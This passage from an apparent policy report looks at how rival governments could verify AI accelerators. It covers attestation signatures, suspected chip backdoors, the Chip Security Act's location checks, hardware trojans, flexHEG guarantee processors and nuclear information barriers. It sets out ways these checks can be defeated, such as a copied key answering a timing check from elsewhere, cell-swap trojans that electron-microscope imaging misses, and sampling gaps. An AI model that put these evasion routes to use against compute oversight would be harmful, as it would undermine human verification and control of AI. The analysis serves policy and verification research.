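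Some customers might also excuse a chipmaker for a false report about one of State A's own data centres, since it would not expose any customer's data and could be seen as espionage against a rival. Those who wanted to leave would have few alternatives except other American makers. Nvidia would risk losing its remaining sales in China, but by Bessent's account orders there were already low. Huawei would have less to fear from foreign customers if it sold most of its accelerators at home.

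The objection is strongest when the company makes its own decisions. It would then be what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught, and a modest chance of discovery might be enough to keep it honest. A government that wanted a decisive lead in AI might accept a much higher risk, and the company would be the one losing customers. If an intelligence service stole the key, the company would have no chance to weigh the risk.

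### What if someone breaks the signatures?

A mathematical weakness in the signature scheme would let someone forge reports without a copied key, an insider or access to the machine. Nvidia specifies ECDSA P-384, with the hash function SHA-384, for the switch-system components that sign attestations, and its GPU reports very probably use the same scheme. AMD's processor reports also use ECDSA P-384, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*.

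ECDSA is a signature method based on elliptic curves, and P-384 is the curve used here. The private key is a large number *d*. The public key is the point *Q* = *dG*, a fixed point *G* added to itself *d* times under the curve's rule for addition. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick. Computing *d* from *Q* with the best publicly known general method takes about 2¹⁹² steps for P-384, far beyond any computer, and about 2¹²⁸ for P-256, a smaller and very common curve. Anyone who found a much faster method could calculate the private key from the public key in Nvidia's root certificate and certify any number of GPUs that don't exist.

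This possibility became less remote in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

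The statement therefore neither shows nor rules out that someone can forge a GPU's report. Most of the public clues come from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued three days earlier. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the agency asked operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and still accepted P-384 for root certificates. He concluded that 256-bit curves such as P-256 were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought, while P-384 might do as a stopgap. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) reached a similar view but relied partly on Valsorda's analysis, so it is not independent support. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384, and the new advisory would probably have done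 so even without a new attack.

A weakness that ruined P-256 could leave P-384 usable. For example, if a hypothetical attack cut both exponents by a quarter, breaking P-256 would take 2⁹⁶ steps, which a very rich attacker might manage, but breaking P-384 would still take 2¹⁴⁴, which is out of reach. So on Valsorda's reading, GPU reports are probably safe for now. But the public doesn't know what the new method is or how it scales, and he warns that attacks only get better.

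China has a further reason for doubt. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to them, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. If P-384 turned out to be affected, the US government could have known long before China's, and the main public reassurance about the curve comes from an American intelligence agency. The US could also be unaware of a weakness that China knows about. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that American labs are not the only research labs, and a Chinese lab that found a similar method might tell only its own government.

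The makers could move to post-quantum signatures, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is adding post-quantum cryptography to its confidential computing. Replacing the keys in existing GPUs would be harder, since the fused identity key is immutable, according to Gu and colleagues. New firmware might be able to create a second, post-quantum key, but the old key would have to sign the certificate for it. State B would therefore want to collect those certificates while it still had good reason to trust P-384. Hurst similarly warns that adding a new root certificate does not protect anyone who still accepts the old one.

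## What grounds do governments have for suspecting foreign chips?

Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor, a hidden way into a device that someone put there on purpose, in an AI accelerator, whether American or Chinese. Researchers have found flaws in Nvidia's protections, such as the unencrypted metadata that Gu and colleagues reported, but nothing public suggests that Nvidia left them deliberately. The lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders can't read the firmware and can barely inspect the circuits. Governments therefore base their suspicions on what states have done with other suppliers and on what politicians say they want chips to do.

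### Crypto AG

The best-documented case of a state using a technology supplier against its customers is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. Papers that the US National Security Agency declassified in 2015 include its cryptologist William Friedman's account of visiting the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, in 1955 to seek his cooperation. In November 2020 the Swiss parliament's Control Delegation, which oversees the country's intelligence services, reported that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign intelligence services owned the company. Swiss intelligence had also known that the company exported machines whose encryption could realistically be broken. According to an internal CIA history that journalists had obtained earlier that year, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service bought the company in 1970. That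 history was leaked, but the Swiss inquiry supports its main claim.

Some customers were suspicious long before anyone had proof. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. According to the CIA history, several other countries suspended or cancelled their contracts after the affair, but Iran started buying again almost immediately. So a maker doesn't necessarily lose its customers when it comes under suspicion, even the customer that first acted on it.

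The case gives China a reason to worry about American suppliers. The US government for decades secretly owned the company that made the machines, and customers with their own codebreakers failed to prove it. The case also counts against relying on a maker in a neutral country, since Swiss neutrality was part of the machines' appeal.

The Crypto AG case is weaker evidence about GPUs. A cipher machine with a weak algorithm needed no hidden channel, because customers transmitted the encrypted messages themselves and codebreakers only had to listen. A GPU that leaked model weights would have to send them out over the operator's own cables. Forged attestation is a closer parallel, since a forger with a copied key needs no hidden channel either. Intelligence agencies also owned Crypto AG, which was a private company. Nvidia is a listed company with far more employees, customers and outside researchers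 who might notice something, and no public document shows a similar arrangement between Nvidia and any government.

### Chinese equipment in the West

Western governments have restricted Chinese equipment mainly because of what Beijing could demand from Chinese companies. In 2012 the US House intelligence committee recommended keeping Huawei and ZTE out of government systems, after the companies failed to satisfy it about their ties to the Chinese state. The committee put some of its material in a classified annex. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law strengthened the argument by requiring organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. In 2020 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through the interfaces built for police wiretaps. Huawei denied this, and the officials did not publish their evidence.

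Britain had the best opportunity to inspect Huawei's products for itself. From 2010, a Huawei-funded centre in Banbury examined the company's equipment and source code, later under the supervision of a British-led board. In 2019 the board reported serious defects in Huawei's software, but also that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. The inspectors had also been unable to confirm that the source code they read matched the software running in British networks. The government banned Huawei from the country's 5G networks in July 2020, saying that new American sanctions would force the company to use components whose security Britain could no longer assess.

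In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on the circuit boards of servers sold by Supermicro, an American company that also builds servers for Nvidia's GPUs. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

The official restrictions on Chinese semiconductors don't depend on a discovery of that kind. From December 2027, an American law will stop federal agencies from buying certain products that contain chips from SMIC and two Chinese memory makers. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators could break export rules, because Huawei had probably had them made with American technology and without a licence. That trade-law argument would apply even to a chip that worked exactly as claimed. The House's defence bill for 2027 would also ban the Pentagon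 from buying some Chinese chips made of silicon carbide, a material used in power electronics. Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) gives China's strategy to control the supply as the reason.

### The H20 dispute

The Chinese regulator's complaint about Nvidia in 2025 also included little technical evidence. Nvidia had designed the H20, a slower accelerator, to meet US limits on exports to China. The US government still began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, and Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments. In July the government agreed to let sales resume.

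On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 chip and provide supporting documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not describe any test of an H20.

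According to Export Compliance Daily, Nvidia answered within a week that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that these would give hackers a way in. Both the accusation and the denial were hard to check.

H20 sales collapsed even though the regulator had not proved its case. In August news agencies reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work, and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to suspend production. The Financial Times reported in September that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's H20 sales were $4.6 billion in the quarter when Washington imposed the licence requirement, but only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

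Beijing probably had motives besides security. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV complained that the H20 was unsafe, not advanced and not environmentally friendly. In 2023 the regulator had also cited serious security problems without describing them, when it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips made by the American company Micron.

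In early 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules allowing Nvidia to sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, Newsday reported. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the policy did not appear to be altering China's push to build its own AI technology. A buyer worried about backdoors would act much like one that wanted to support its own industry, so the fall in purchases is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers found or believed.

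### The Chip Security Act

In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that American officials had hidden location devices in selected chip shipments that they feared smugglers would divert to China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes the report. The devices travelled with the goods and were not part of the chips. But if the report is right, an American agency was willing to interfere with chip shipments without telling the buyers.

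The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would do the tracking openly. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips, so that officials could check whether someone had diverted them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. A legal attestation is apparently a company's own statement, not a report signed by a chip.

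The House committee's March 2026 version of the bill, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), also allows mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware. Commerce would have a year after enactment to impose the first requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would also have to make companies report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, including evidence of tampering.

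The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In July lawmakers moved to add it and two other China-related bills to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

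*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last one needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the defence bill. One of the other bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress usually passes the defence bill, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not by 5 December.

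### Could Nvidia track its chips?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this".

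Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview, in which Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. The claim therefore rests on the recollection of one politician who wants the bill to pass.

Nvidia gave the claim some support on 30 November, when it announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia had introduced it in 2025, and more than 100,000 GPUs in data centres already used it, though TechPowerUp's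 *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* notes that it had been largely optional. The announcement shows that Nvidia thinks a location check can work on a large fleet with a cooperative owner, but it doesn't show that the check can catch a determined smuggler.

### How a location check relates to attestation

Fleet Intelligence estimates location partly from communications delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In the simplest such check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, as a verifier does in attestation, and times the signed reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 100*t* kilometres away.

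Suppose a company declares that a GPU is in Singapore. If the GPU answers a server there in 3 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of the server. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a reply over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. This is why IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours this method over GPS, which is more precise but easier to fake.

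The signed reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance, and an attestation report gives measurements, but neither can be trusted if the key has been copied. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would reply on time while the GPU ran in Shenzhen.

Location checks could also help State B notice chips that never send an attestation report, if the results went into a register of every accelerator and its approximate location. Rehman points out that the Act would let Commerce keep such a record of exported chips, which could later help verify a treaty. But the record would not include Nvidia chips that stayed in the United States or any of Huawei's, so it would help the United States count some of the accelerators in China without helping China count those in the United States.

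Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using a chip. A GPU in Singapore, according to Tech Policy Press, might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 partly address this by requiring a licence to ship advanced accelerators to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from barred countries. Neither the rules nor location checks can show which model the GPU is running.

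### How Washington and Beijing read the checks

Supporters in Washington see location checks as a way to enforce export controls. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast worries about chips reaching the Chinese military, and another supporter, John Moolenaar, speaks of "denying our adversaries access to computing power". *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It concludes that a system based on timed replies, with physical inspections of suspicious cases, would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

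For Beijing, the same bill supports the accusation it made in 2025, when its regulator cited American calls for tracking as a reason to question the H20. The checks Nvidia now requires are public, so they are not a backdoor in the usual sense. But judging by Nvidia's announcement, a Chinese neocloud renting out H200s would have to run software that helps the US government audit its machines. It would also have to trust that the software does nothing else.

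A location check alone does not let anyone turn a chip off. Rep. Foster wants to go further next year with a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Whoever issued the licences could then disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence. That would be close to the kill switch Nvidia said its products should never have, though the law would require it openly.

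The Chip Security Act's goals are in tension. The version in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025) expresses the hope that American technology will be the foundation of AI around the world, while CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips would preserve global trust in that technology. CSET recommends that a trusted third party run the timing servers to avoid conflicts of interest, but BIS would certify that party. This might reassure American regulators who don't want Nvidia to police its own sales, but China would still be relying on an organisation the US government had chosen.

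## Can rivals build or inspect a device that both of them trust?

Two rival governments could examine a chip together or design a new one, instead of relying on a chip maker that answers to one of them. They would have to show that the chip contains no hardware trojan, and engineers have no reliable way to do that for modern chips. Weapons laboratories have struggled with a similar problem since the late 1980s, when they began building instruments to check nuclear warheads. The instruments that come closest to satisfying both sides are far simpler than any AI chip.

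### Why testing can't clear a chip

A chip factory tests its products by feeding them inputs and comparing the outputs with what the design should produce. This catches manufacturing faults, and it might catch a trojan that is always active. But a trojan can also stay inactive until the chip receives a trigger, such as a particular 64-bit number. The testers don't know the number, and trying all 2⁶⁴ possibilities at a billion a second would take about 585 years, so a chip that passes could still contain a trojan.

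The extra circuitry is also hard to find. Flashbots estimates that recognising a 64-bit number takes more than 400 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion, according to the University of Florida's *AI Policy Guide #1*, so the trigger would use about two billionths of the chip's transistors.

Someone could plant a trojan at any point from the start of design to delivery. Engineers first describe the chip's logic in code. Design software turns the code into a netlist, which lists the gates and their connections, and then into a layout file that fixes the shape of every layer. The engineers usually buy some parts, such as memory controllers, from other companies. A dishonest employee, a supplier or the maker of the design software could add a trojan before the layout exists. Later, an attacker could alter the layout file on its way to the foundry, the masks (the stencils that the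 foundry prints from) or the manufacturing process. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from the US standards agency, places the risk of trojans mainly in design and manufacturing, and much less once the chip is in use.

An inspector who compares the finished chip with the designer's layout might find a trojan that the foundry added, but not one that the designer added, because the chip would still match the layout. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier who distrusts the designer has to check both that the chip matches its design and that the design has no backdoors.

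### Looking at the silicon

To compare a chip with its layout, inspectors grind or etch away its layers and photograph each one with a scanning electron microscope. This is slow and expensive, destroys the chip, and can miss some changes.

A transistor's behaviour depends partly on dopants, impurities that the foundry adds to the silicon to control how it conducts. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites researchers who made trojans by changing only the dopants, without adding gates or altering the layout. Cankaya thinks such trojans are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, while Flashbots says that destructive analysis has detected them. The two views may be compatible. Some microscope techniques can show differences in doping, but producing uniform images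 of them across a whole chip would be costly and difficult. An inspector who already suspected one small area would have a much better chance than one who had to search the whole chip.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) examines how often two standard cells with different functions look the same to an inspector. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits that each do something simple, such as reversing a signal, and designers assemble most of a chip's logic from a library of them. An attacker could swap one cell for another from the same library without any unusual doping.

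The researchers used a public set of electron-microscope images of four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes (smaller numbers mean finer features). For each type of cell, they averaged many images to remove noise and recorded the positions of the vias, vertical connections that show up as bright spots. They then compared cells of the same width. All four cell libraries contained pairs of cells with different functions that were hard or impossible to tell apart in the images, and the problem was worst in the 28-nanometre library. Most of these pairs were logical opposites, meaning one cell outputs 1 whenever the other outputs 0.

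An earlier study of the same images also found that detection got worse at 28 nanometres, but it could not establish whether the images or the cells were the cause. Dorschel and colleagues concluded that the cells are largely the cause, which suggests that sharper images of the same type would not solve the problem. To show that the weakness matters, they designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor, that inspectors would not see in images like these. They note that one person with access to the files could make such a swap without the rest of the foundry knowing.

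The study also describes a defence in which the designer works out in advance which cells look alike and tells the design software not to use them. This makes the chip only slightly larger or slower. The team's comparison method also caught every trojan that the earlier researchers had planted in the four chips, although those were easier to see. But the team assumes that the designer is honest and that the attacker only swaps cells. They think no practical defence exists against a foundry that can change anything. Advanced accelerators also have much finer features than the 28-nanometre chip, so they are probably harder to inspect than these results suggest.

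Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the defences available from design through manufacturing and concluded that none is enough alone. They propose combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips whose corruption would do the most harm. Neutral authorities would do the checking, using data that manufacturers share in ways that protect trade secrets. A treaty might require every available check for the small processor that signs attestation reports, but only a few for a cooling controller. This would make the cost more manageable, but both governments would have to accept the neutral authorities, and each defence still has gaps.

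### Destroying a sample

Inspectors can't use a chip after taking it apart, so they have to judge a batch from a sample. If an attacker plants *n* corrupted chips in a large batch and inspectors examine a random fraction *p* of it, they have a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of picking at least one corrupted chip.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest inspecting about one chip in a thousand. If an attacker planted 1,000 corrupted chips, there would be a 63 per cent chance that the sample included at least one. With 72 corrupted chips, enough for State A's rack, the chance falls to 7 per cent, and with a single one it is 0.1 per cent. The inspectors would also have to recognise the trojan in the sampled chip.

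Inspecting only a sample of chips protects the verifier, State B, better than the prover, State A. State B worries mostly about large-scale cheating, and Aarne and Petrie note that secretly training a powerful model would take many corrupted chips. State A worries about theft, and one corrupted chip might be enough to steal a model, so protecting State A would require a much higher sampling rate. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up inspection by running several stages in parallel and scanning only certain components, such as the module that holds the keys.

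A lottery could help both sides. If State A's chips were drawn at random from a common pool, a dishonest maker couldn't send corrupted chips to State A's data centre and clean ones to the inspectors. Flashbots recommends this, as do Aarne and Petrie.

Another problem is who examines the chips. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop of cryptographers, lists several difficulties without claiming to solve them. An examiner who reports a trojan has destroyed much of the evidence, and a half-dismantled chip can no longer use its key to prove which chip it was. A lazy examiner might report that a chip is fine without checking it. The workshop considered testing examiners by slipping deliberately altered chips into the sample, but the maker would have to help, which creates another opening for fraud. Under a treaty, each government could examine its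 own sample, which would deal with laziness. But if China announced that it had found a trojan in an Nvidia chip, Washington could reply that China had faked the pictures. The workshop also suggested examining chips in front of witnesses, as in a vote recount, which seems more useful here.

Methods that leave the chip intact would avoid some of these problems. The most detailed uses X-rays from a machine the size of a building. A cheaper one shines infrared light through the back of the chip. The light passes through silicon but not metal, so the image shows where there are no transistors but not the wiring above. This method could expose a large trojan but probably not a change in doping. It also needs the back of the chip to be bare, which rules out some anti-tamper coatings.

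### Open designs

Comparing chips won't expose a trojan they all share, so inspectors need a design they have reason to trust. Several projects publish their designs. OpenTitan is a small open-source security chip that checks firmware and protects keys, and Caliptra is a similar block that companies can build into larger processors.

These projects are only partly open. A chip's final layout reveals manufacturing details that foundries treat as trade secrets, so OpenTitan publishes its logic but not all of its layout. Anyone can look for mistakes in the published logic, but outsiders can't easily check that a chip matches it. When Flashbots surveyed the field, the finest process with openly published details was 130 nanometres. Moving the same chip from 28 to 130 nanometres can make it about 20 times more expensive and 5 to 10 times worse in power and speed. This might be acceptable for a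 small security chip, but not for an accelerator. Flashbots suggests that a foundry could show the secret layout to several chosen parties, who would confirm that an image of the chip matches the public logic. One honest party might be enough to expose a false match. If the foundry agreed, a treaty could give each government a place in the group.

A published design can also contain a deliberate weakness that looks innocent. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards, the cipher DES and the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. The DES case shows how hard it is to judge such changes from outside. In the 1970s the NSA influenced part of the cipher without explaining why, and it took about two decades for cryptographers to learn that this part protected it against an attack that was not yet public. The cipher's short key, however, did make it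 weaker.

Aarne and Petrie therefore think that suspicious governments may insist on a completely new design, with engineers from both sides justifying every choice to one another. They think the case for a new design is strongest for the physical protection against tampering, which is hard to prove sound. A chip's logic is easier to check after the fact, because engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that it is correct, so an existing open design might do for that part. But even with an open security block, the rest of the accelerator would be closed. A flawless Caliptra could still sign a measurement of firmware that nobody outside the company has read. Dorschel and colleagues hid their backdoor in Ibex, the processor inside OpenTitan. Ibex's open design did not prevent the swap, because an attacker would make the swap after the design was finished.

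### Keys that more than one party controls

Parties other than the maker can also vouch for a chip's key. A chip can generate its own private key from electrical noise, and Flashbots points out that it could wait to do so until someone inspects it or the owner receives it. People who handled the chip earlier would then have had no key to copy. Both governments could witness the key's creation and sign a certificate for the public key, and State B would then check its own signature instead of Nvidia's.

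This would remove Nvidia's power to certify GPUs that don't exist, but the chip itself could still be dishonest. A corrupted noise generator might produce keys that look random to a tester but that its designer can predict. Whoever signs the firmware could also approve a version that leaked the key, so Baker and colleagues say a treaty would have to restrict the designer's usual authority over firmware updates. For the verification hardware proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest that a group of states could hold that authority, with a minimum number of them having to approve each change.

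Two governments could each supply a security chip for the same device. Aarne and Petrie describe a design that passes all data through both chips and locks the device if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one chip would fail unless the other had it as well. Other countries could trust the device if they thought the two governments were not working together. Aarne and Petrie hope the added cost would be modest, for example raising overhead from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the accelerator's price.

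Both sides would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs and the case around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one side's case inside the other's. Locking would also let either side shut down the other's accelerators by making its own chip give wrong answers. China's regulator has already complained about the possibility of remote shutdown in the H20, and it would probably object to an American component designed to allow it. Both security chips would also get their information from the same accelerator, so if it misreported its firmware, both would sign the same false report.

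### Fingerprints in the silicon

No foundry can make two chips that are exactly alike. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that uses these accidental differences to produce a value unique to the chip. With some error correction, the circuit gives the same value each time, so the chip can derive its key from that value instead of storing the key in fuses. Designers also hope that opening the chip to read the value will disturb the structure and destroy the value. Flashbots favours combining a PUF with a key made from electrical noise, so that a thief would need both.

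*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) applies the idea to a sensor designed not to need trusted electronics, partly because attackers can alter electronics below the transistor level.

A PUF could make it harder for State A to extract a key from its own accelerators, or for a factory to keep copies. But it only identifies the chip, and a verifier would recognise the fingerprint of a chip with a trojan just as reliably. A trojan could also make the fingerprints less varied, and so easier to guess. Flashbots thinks doping changes made for this purpose may be among the hardest to find with infrared imaging. The claim that nobody can read a PUF without destroying it depends on the attackers' skill, and Flashbots sees no way to gain confidence in it except by building open versions and attacking them.

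### A second processor beside the accelerator

The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would leave the accelerator largely unchanged and add a device to monitor it. Three 2025 reports for ARIA, a British government research funder, describe the proposal. A guarantee processor would sit between the accelerator and the outside world, check the accelerator's work against agreed rules and sign the results. A secure enclosure would surround both chips to prevent tampering.

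If the rule limited how much computation could go into one model, each guarantee processor would count the operations on its own accelerator. The processors would then add up their counts by exchanging encrypted, signed messages. State B would receive a signed statement that the total was below the limit, without learning the exact figure or anything about the model.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) prefer the interlock, a design that puts the guarantee processor directly on the accelerator's data path. One way to build it is to replace the network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to other machines. The guarantee processor could then check what enters and leaves without relying on the accelerator's reports. For verification, the enclosure only has to show signs of tampering. If the device must also enforce a promise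 about future use, it has to respond to tampering by disabling the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rules.

Petrie and Aarne compare several ways to add the device:

| Method | Advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Build it into the accelerator | Best access to the data, hardest to remove | Needs the maker's help and takes years |
| Attach it to existing accelerators | Faster, and less dependent on the maker | Easier to disconnect |
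| Change the firmware | Can use chips already in place | Relies on the maker's closed hardware |
| Change the software | Quickest | Easiest to alter or replace |

They estimate that it would take one to four years to change all the leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new accelerators to displace the old ones at the frontier. A maker that started in December 2026 would therefore reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034. The reports' 2027 target for large-scale deployment now looks realistic only for improvised versions. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, calls for a dedicated public research programme to develop the technology.

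The guarantee processor is itself a chip that a foundry has to make. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of every major bloc watch the factory, that manufacturing machines need their approval before producing any other design, and that someone other than the manufacturer test each processor. These measures would make a trojan much riskier to plant, but inspectors would still rely on the same imperfect sampling and imaging. Their job would be easier because they would be examining a small, open chip instead of a closed one with 208 billion transistors. They could also choose an older manufacturing process, whose chips are easier to photograph, but those chips might be too slow for a guarantee processor on the accelerator's data path.

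Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of such a device is technically feasible, but they admit that early versions may have to compromise on security. Cankaya advises researchers to strongly de-prioritise general-purpose processors and accelerators that two rival states could both trust, arguing that nobody can prove that an advanced chip contains no trojan and that a treaty might need a system within weeks or months. They disagree partly because they are considering different timescales. If a government had ten years and the cooperation of the chip makers, flexHEGs might be worth the effort, but it could not count on them for an agreement signed next year.

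### Measuring a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear arms control has the longest record of attempts to build a device that rivals both trust. An inspector who wants to confirm that the other side is dismantling a real warhead could measure the radiation it emits. But the measurements would also reveal how much plutonium or uranium the weapon contains and how it is arranged, which are among a nuclear state's most closely held secrets. From the late 1980s, laboratories tried to solve this with an information barrier, which keeps the full measurement sealed inside the instrument and shows the inspector only a result such as a green or red light.

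Some of these instruments check attributes, such as whether an object contains more than an agreed amount of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, which is a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile. Template systems can use simpler detectors and finish in minutes instead of hours, but someone has to store the template, which is also secret.

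The host is in State A's position, and the inspector is in State B's. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes the conflict between them. The host has to certify that the instrument won't reveal secrets. The inspector has to authenticate it, which means making sure that the green light reflects what is really in the container. Each job is fairly easy alone. But the barrier that protects the host's secrets also hides data that would help the inspector judge the result, and each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private. If the host examines it last, it could add a switch that always produces a green light, and if the inspector does, it could add a transmitter.

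MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos suggested that both sides design the instrument together and build several copies. The host certifies them all, and the inspector then picks one at random for the measurement and takes another home to dismantle. The host knows that the instrument in use is one it has certified, and it never has to let the inspector take away the instrument that measured the warhead. The inspector has a fair chance of finding any trick. But the inspector still has to keep control of the chosen copy inside the host's building, where it is hard to test the instrument with a radioactive sample that the host can't identify. The procedure also assumes that both sides want the agreement to succeed.

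In a related scheme, the inspector supplies *n* copies, and the host examines and destroys all but two. If a trick works only when both surviving copies contain it, and the inspector has tampered with exactly two, the chance that both survive is 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 per cent with ten copies. If one tampered copy were enough to leak the secret, the chance that it survived would be 2/*n*, or 20 per cent with ten copies.

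### What the laboratories built

Brookhaven National Laboratory began work on CIVET, one of the earliest information barriers, in the late 1980s. It checked attributes and ran custom software without a general-purpose operating system. In 1999 Sandia National Laboratories built TRADS for START III, a planned treaty between the United States and Russia that never came about. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) records a test that year at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads.

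Sandia developed TRIS, which used templates, between 1999 and 2001. Its sealed steel case held one computer for the secret data and another for the display. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010) describes the flaws that the laboratory later tried to fix. The first version had an important component outside the protected case, and a programmable logic chip inside held data that the software checks did not cover. To hash all of the system's firmware, Sandia's engineers first had to write their own routine to read the chip, 304 bits at a time, with the data arranged differently at each address. The old method of checking the case for drilled and repaired holes took about 20 minutes. A new one, which used a flash of heat and a thermal camera, took seconds but missed the smallest hole in the first trial.

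Other projects kept running into the complexity of their own electronics. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, list the hardware that processed the data:

| Project | Data-processing electronics | Difficulty for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
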